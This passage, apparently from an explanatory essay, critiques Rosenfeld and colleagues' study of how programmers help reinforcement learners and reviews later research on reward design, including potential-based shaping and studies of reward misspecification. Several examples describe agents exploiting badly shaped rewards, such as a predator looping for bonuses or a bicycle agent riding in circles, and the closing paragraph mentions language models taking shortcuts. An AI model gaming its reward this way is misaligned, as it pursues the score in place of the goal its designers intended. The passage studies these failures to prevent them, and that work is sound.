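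Similarities also take more computing time, because the agent updates many entries after every move. The soccer expert's similarity and combined agents took 38 to 40 seconds for an evaluation that his shaping agent finished in about 4.5. The learning curves are plotted by number of games, so they don't show this extra time. It would matter little if each game were slow or expensive, for example with a physical robot, but in a fast simulation the shaping agent could play many more games in the same time.

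Rosenfeld and his colleagues think the students failed in Mario because 45 minutes was too short. As support, they write that the Mario expert needed significantly more time than the experts on the other two games. But by their own figures, the Pursuit expert took longer, at three hours per agent. Students did well in Pursuit with a quarter of that time, so an expert's hours are a poor guide to how long a student needs. The reported times are also rough. The Pursuit expert supposedly spent three hours on his abstraction agent too, although he had taken the abstraction unchanged from an earlier paper.

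### One expert for each game

Because only one expert worked on each game, the researchers could not separate the effects of the person, the game and the method. In Mario, shaping got worse as the expert put in more work, which could have been due to the game's complexity, that programmer's way of working or a general limit of shaping. If all three experts had worked on all three games, the researchers could have checked whether the pattern depended on the person or the game. They trained each agent many times, but this shows only how reliably one expert's function works, not what another expert would have written.

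The experiment provides even less evidence about abstraction, because only the soccer expert wrote one. The Pursuit expert kept a published scheme that groups nearby states into overlapping blocks, and the Mario expert kept the 27-variable description by Suay and colleagues. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that abstraction improved on basic Q-learning for the experts but came last among the methods in every game. In Mario, they could not compare abstraction with basic Q-learning because they never tested a learner without the abstraction.

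The experts' results may also reflect the order in which they used the methods. The researchers varied this order for the students, but all three experts wrote their similarity agent before their shaping agent, so they knew the game better by the time they worked on shaping. The Mario expert said that shaping was easier because of this experience, not because of the method. In the IJCAI paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues report no shaping or combined agents by the experts, so the experts may have added them months later.

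There is also some doubt about who designed the earlier functions. In the workshop paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the same abstractions and similarities in the first person ("we define", "we noticed") and mention no recruited experts. In the IJCAI paper and the journal article, they credit the designs to experts who were not co-authors. The "we" may be loose wording, because in the AAMAS abstract from the same month they refer to "the expert" who worked on soccer. The difference matters because the study was meant to find out how methods work for people who did not invent them.

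## What the findings mean for people who specify goals

The researchers, rather than the participants, decided what the agents in these experiments should achieve, which was to win the soccer game, catch the prey quickly or score points in Mario. They judged every agent by its assigned goal, whatever extra rewards its designer had added. So the studies measured how well people can give a learner hints about reaching a goal that someone else has specified, not how well people can specify one. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote about learning speed and designers' effort, and any lesson for goal specification is an inference from their results.

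The separate score also let the students see in the test results if their extra rewards had taught an agent the wrong behaviour. Someone who writes the reward function for a new task often has no other score to check it against. The lack of a separate score matters most for reward shaping, the students' most successful method in Pursuit, because shaping changes the rewards that the agent maximises.

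### How a hint can become a goal

Suppose a designer gives a predator in Pursuit a bonus of 1 for each step towards the prey and no penalty for stepping away. For simplicity, assume that the prey stands still and that later rewards count in full (γ = 1). A predator that walks straight to the prey collects one bonus per step and then a reward of 1 for the catch, which ends the game. If it instead keeps stepping forward and back, it collects a bonus on every second move forever, so the best policy is never to catch the prey.

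Discounting doesn't necessarily help. With γ = 0.9, as in the soccer game, a predator next to the prey gets 2 for catching it at once (a bonus of 1 plus a reward of 1). If it steps away and back forever, its bonuses are worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. Catching the prey is better only if the bonus is below about 0.27. The Pursuit expert's rewards of 10⁻²² were far too small to cause this problem.

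Potential-based shaping removes the incentive whatever the size of the rewards. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Pursuit, Φ could be minus the distance to the prey. With γ = 1, a step closer earns 1 and a step away costs 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. Over a game of n moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

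[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the game never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent can't control where it starts, so the extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's total and can't change which policy is best.

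For the predator next to the prey, Φ(s₀) is −1, so the discounted extra rewards must total 1 whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, catching the prey at once earns 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1. Stepping away earns −0.8 and stepping back earns 1.1, and repeating these two steps forever also gives a discounted total of 1. Only catching the prey also earns the game's own reward, so it is again the best policy. The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If a game can end in several ways and the designer gives the endings different potentials, the hint can again change the goal.

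Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards of this form preserve the best policy. They also proved that any other form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

The best-known failure is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding to a particular place. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

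Rosenfeld and colleagues did not require the students in Pursuit and Mario to use potential-based shaping, and they don't report whether any student's function changed the best policy. Most of the Pursuit students probably avoided the bicycle problem, since they discouraged moves away from the prey as well as rewarding moves toward it. But this works only if the penalty is large enough. With γ = 1, a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, the agent still earns 0.5 each time it moves toward the prey and back.

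### Experts who wrote the whole reward function

Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that researchers should test their techniques with actual programmers, not only apply them themselves. They thought this advice applied beyond methods for adding human knowledge to a learner. Several later studies have tested people other than a method's inventors on the harder job of writing or choosing rewards.

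In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, an hour-long session to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It was hungry after any step on which it didn't eat, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. The participants chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

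The researchers then checked whether the best policy under each person's rewards was also the best for the task. This was true for 25 of the 30 people when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written rewards that failed to encode the task.

Booth and colleagues found that the main cause was how people thought about rewards. Most (83%) judged how good each state was and gave it a matching number. But a learner adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in may be worth more than a good one that it soon has to leave. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent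 then collects 0.3 on most steps, whereas if it goes to the food it eventually has to walk back at −1 a step.

People did not always avoid this mistake, even when they recognised it. Another participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The same person's reward function still gave a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

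Many participants also fitted their rewards too closely to their algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues could assess this for 22 people, who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of them (68%), a function they had tried but not submitted did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, the ranking under one discount factor was almost unrelated to the ranking under another. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave all the students in a task the same learner, so the success of shaping in Pursuit may depend partly on that learner.

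Nearly all the experts (97%) added hints to their rewards, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the task's own score. Designers evidently find shaping natural enough to use even when they don't need it. This supports Rosenfeld and colleagues' view of the method, but it is also worrying because the experts were not required to keep their hints potential-based.

### Goals compared with rewards

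People can also state a goal directly. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared specifying goals with specifying rewards. They recruited people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. In the main test, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They specified each behaviour once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as rewards, by giving scores to combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

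| | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| New videos that showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts and not actions | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The low figure for goals came largely from people listing facts from the middle of the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase, that were no longer true at the end. They were describing the steps instead of the result, and a reward table can accommodate steps more easily than a goal can. Once the videos showed when each fact stopped being true, goals and rewards came out about equal, though that comparison involved only five people.

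Rani and colleagues also marked rewards more leniently, accepting a reward table even if it made other behaviours just as good as the one in the video. Four of the 21 correct tables in the main test were of this kind. Without them, rewards would still have been ahead, by 17 to 8.

Yet in the main test, 87% of people thought goals were easier to specify than rewards. They rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and took about 1.8 times as long to specify rewards. Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given specification. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in workload, but they also preferred goals.

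People's preferences were a poor guide to their results, as with the Mario students, who gave the best ratings to a method that was failing. A company that asked participants in the main test which method to adopt would have chosen goals, which the participants got wrong more than 80% of the time.

The tasks were very simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. They lacked the random thirst and the accumulation of rewards over a long period that had led Booth's experts to make mistakes, so the results don't show that beginners are as good as experts at writing rewards.

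### Feedback based on mistaken beliefs

People can also have a program infer the reward function from their feedback. Such programs usually assume that the person giving feedback understands how the environment works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan a character's route to a cookie past a series of holes. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the character carry out a plan. The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a different shape, or placing obstacles to force a new plan.

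People who thought the character more likely to slip favoured routes that suited slippery ground. On average, the instructions shifted feedback by 0.46 standard deviations through their effect on people's beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. The evidence that beliefs played a role is weaker than the evidence that the instructions mattered, because the researchers randomised only the instructions. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs did not explain. Some people may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the wording described the ground and didn't recommend a route.

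Designers' hints depend on beliefs about the task, such as that the prey in Pursuit has no preferred direction. If such a belief is wrong, the agent may learn badly, but the goal stays the same and the designer may see the problem in the score. When a program infers the goal from a user's feedback, a mistaken belief can become part of the goal. For example, a user who wrongly thinks a shortcut is dangerous may teach the agent to prefer long routes even where a short one is safe.

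### Checking rewards before training

Taylor, Rosenfeld's co-author, later worked on a way to find such problems before training an agent. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The person compares examples of behaviour in pairs. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward function ranks the same way as the person minus the share it ranks the opposite way, so it runs from −1 to 1.

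For example, suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers look reasonable, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than the car earns by staying parked. Most people would rather leave it parked. The other five of the six comparisons among these four options agree with their preferences, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

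Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score, as long as both examples in each pair start under the same conditions. A designer can therefore add hints of this kind without making a sound reward function look worse.

The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a version of Booth's food-and-water task. The practitioners picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The score also lowered their average workload rating from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" preferences came from the task's measure of success, so they were more consistent than a real person's might be.

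In the later moon-landing study, practitioners adjusted the rewards themselves, and Muslimani and colleagues used preferences from a person. Agents landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts if their designers had seen the score and in 20% if they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still slow, since even designers who saw the score made an average of 44 adjustments.

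The score also needs enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the score reliably predicted which reward functions would train preferred agents only above a certain number of comparisons. This analysis used 400, but the paper's earlier experiments on designing rewards used at most 40, and it concluded that the score had probably not helped much in those experiments.

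Even a reliable score shows only that something is wrong, so the designer still has to work out what to change. The Mario students could see how their agents scored, but most of the agents still failed.

### From small tables to language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, but the comparisons between methods in Rosenfeld's studies provide little evidence about these models. A language model has no table of values for a similarity function to adjust, and its neural network already generalises between situations without a designer specifying how. The students also wrote short functions for games with a clear score, which is very different from deciding how to grade a model's answers to open-ended requests.

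The algebra of potential-based shaping carries over better, because it concerns the sum of the rewards and not how the agent stores what it learns. But it only protects a goal that the original rewards express correctly. A developer who penalises a language model for taking shortcuts, for example, wants to change which behaviour is best. The penalty is therefore part of the goal, and a guarantee that the best policy stays the same would defeat its purpose.
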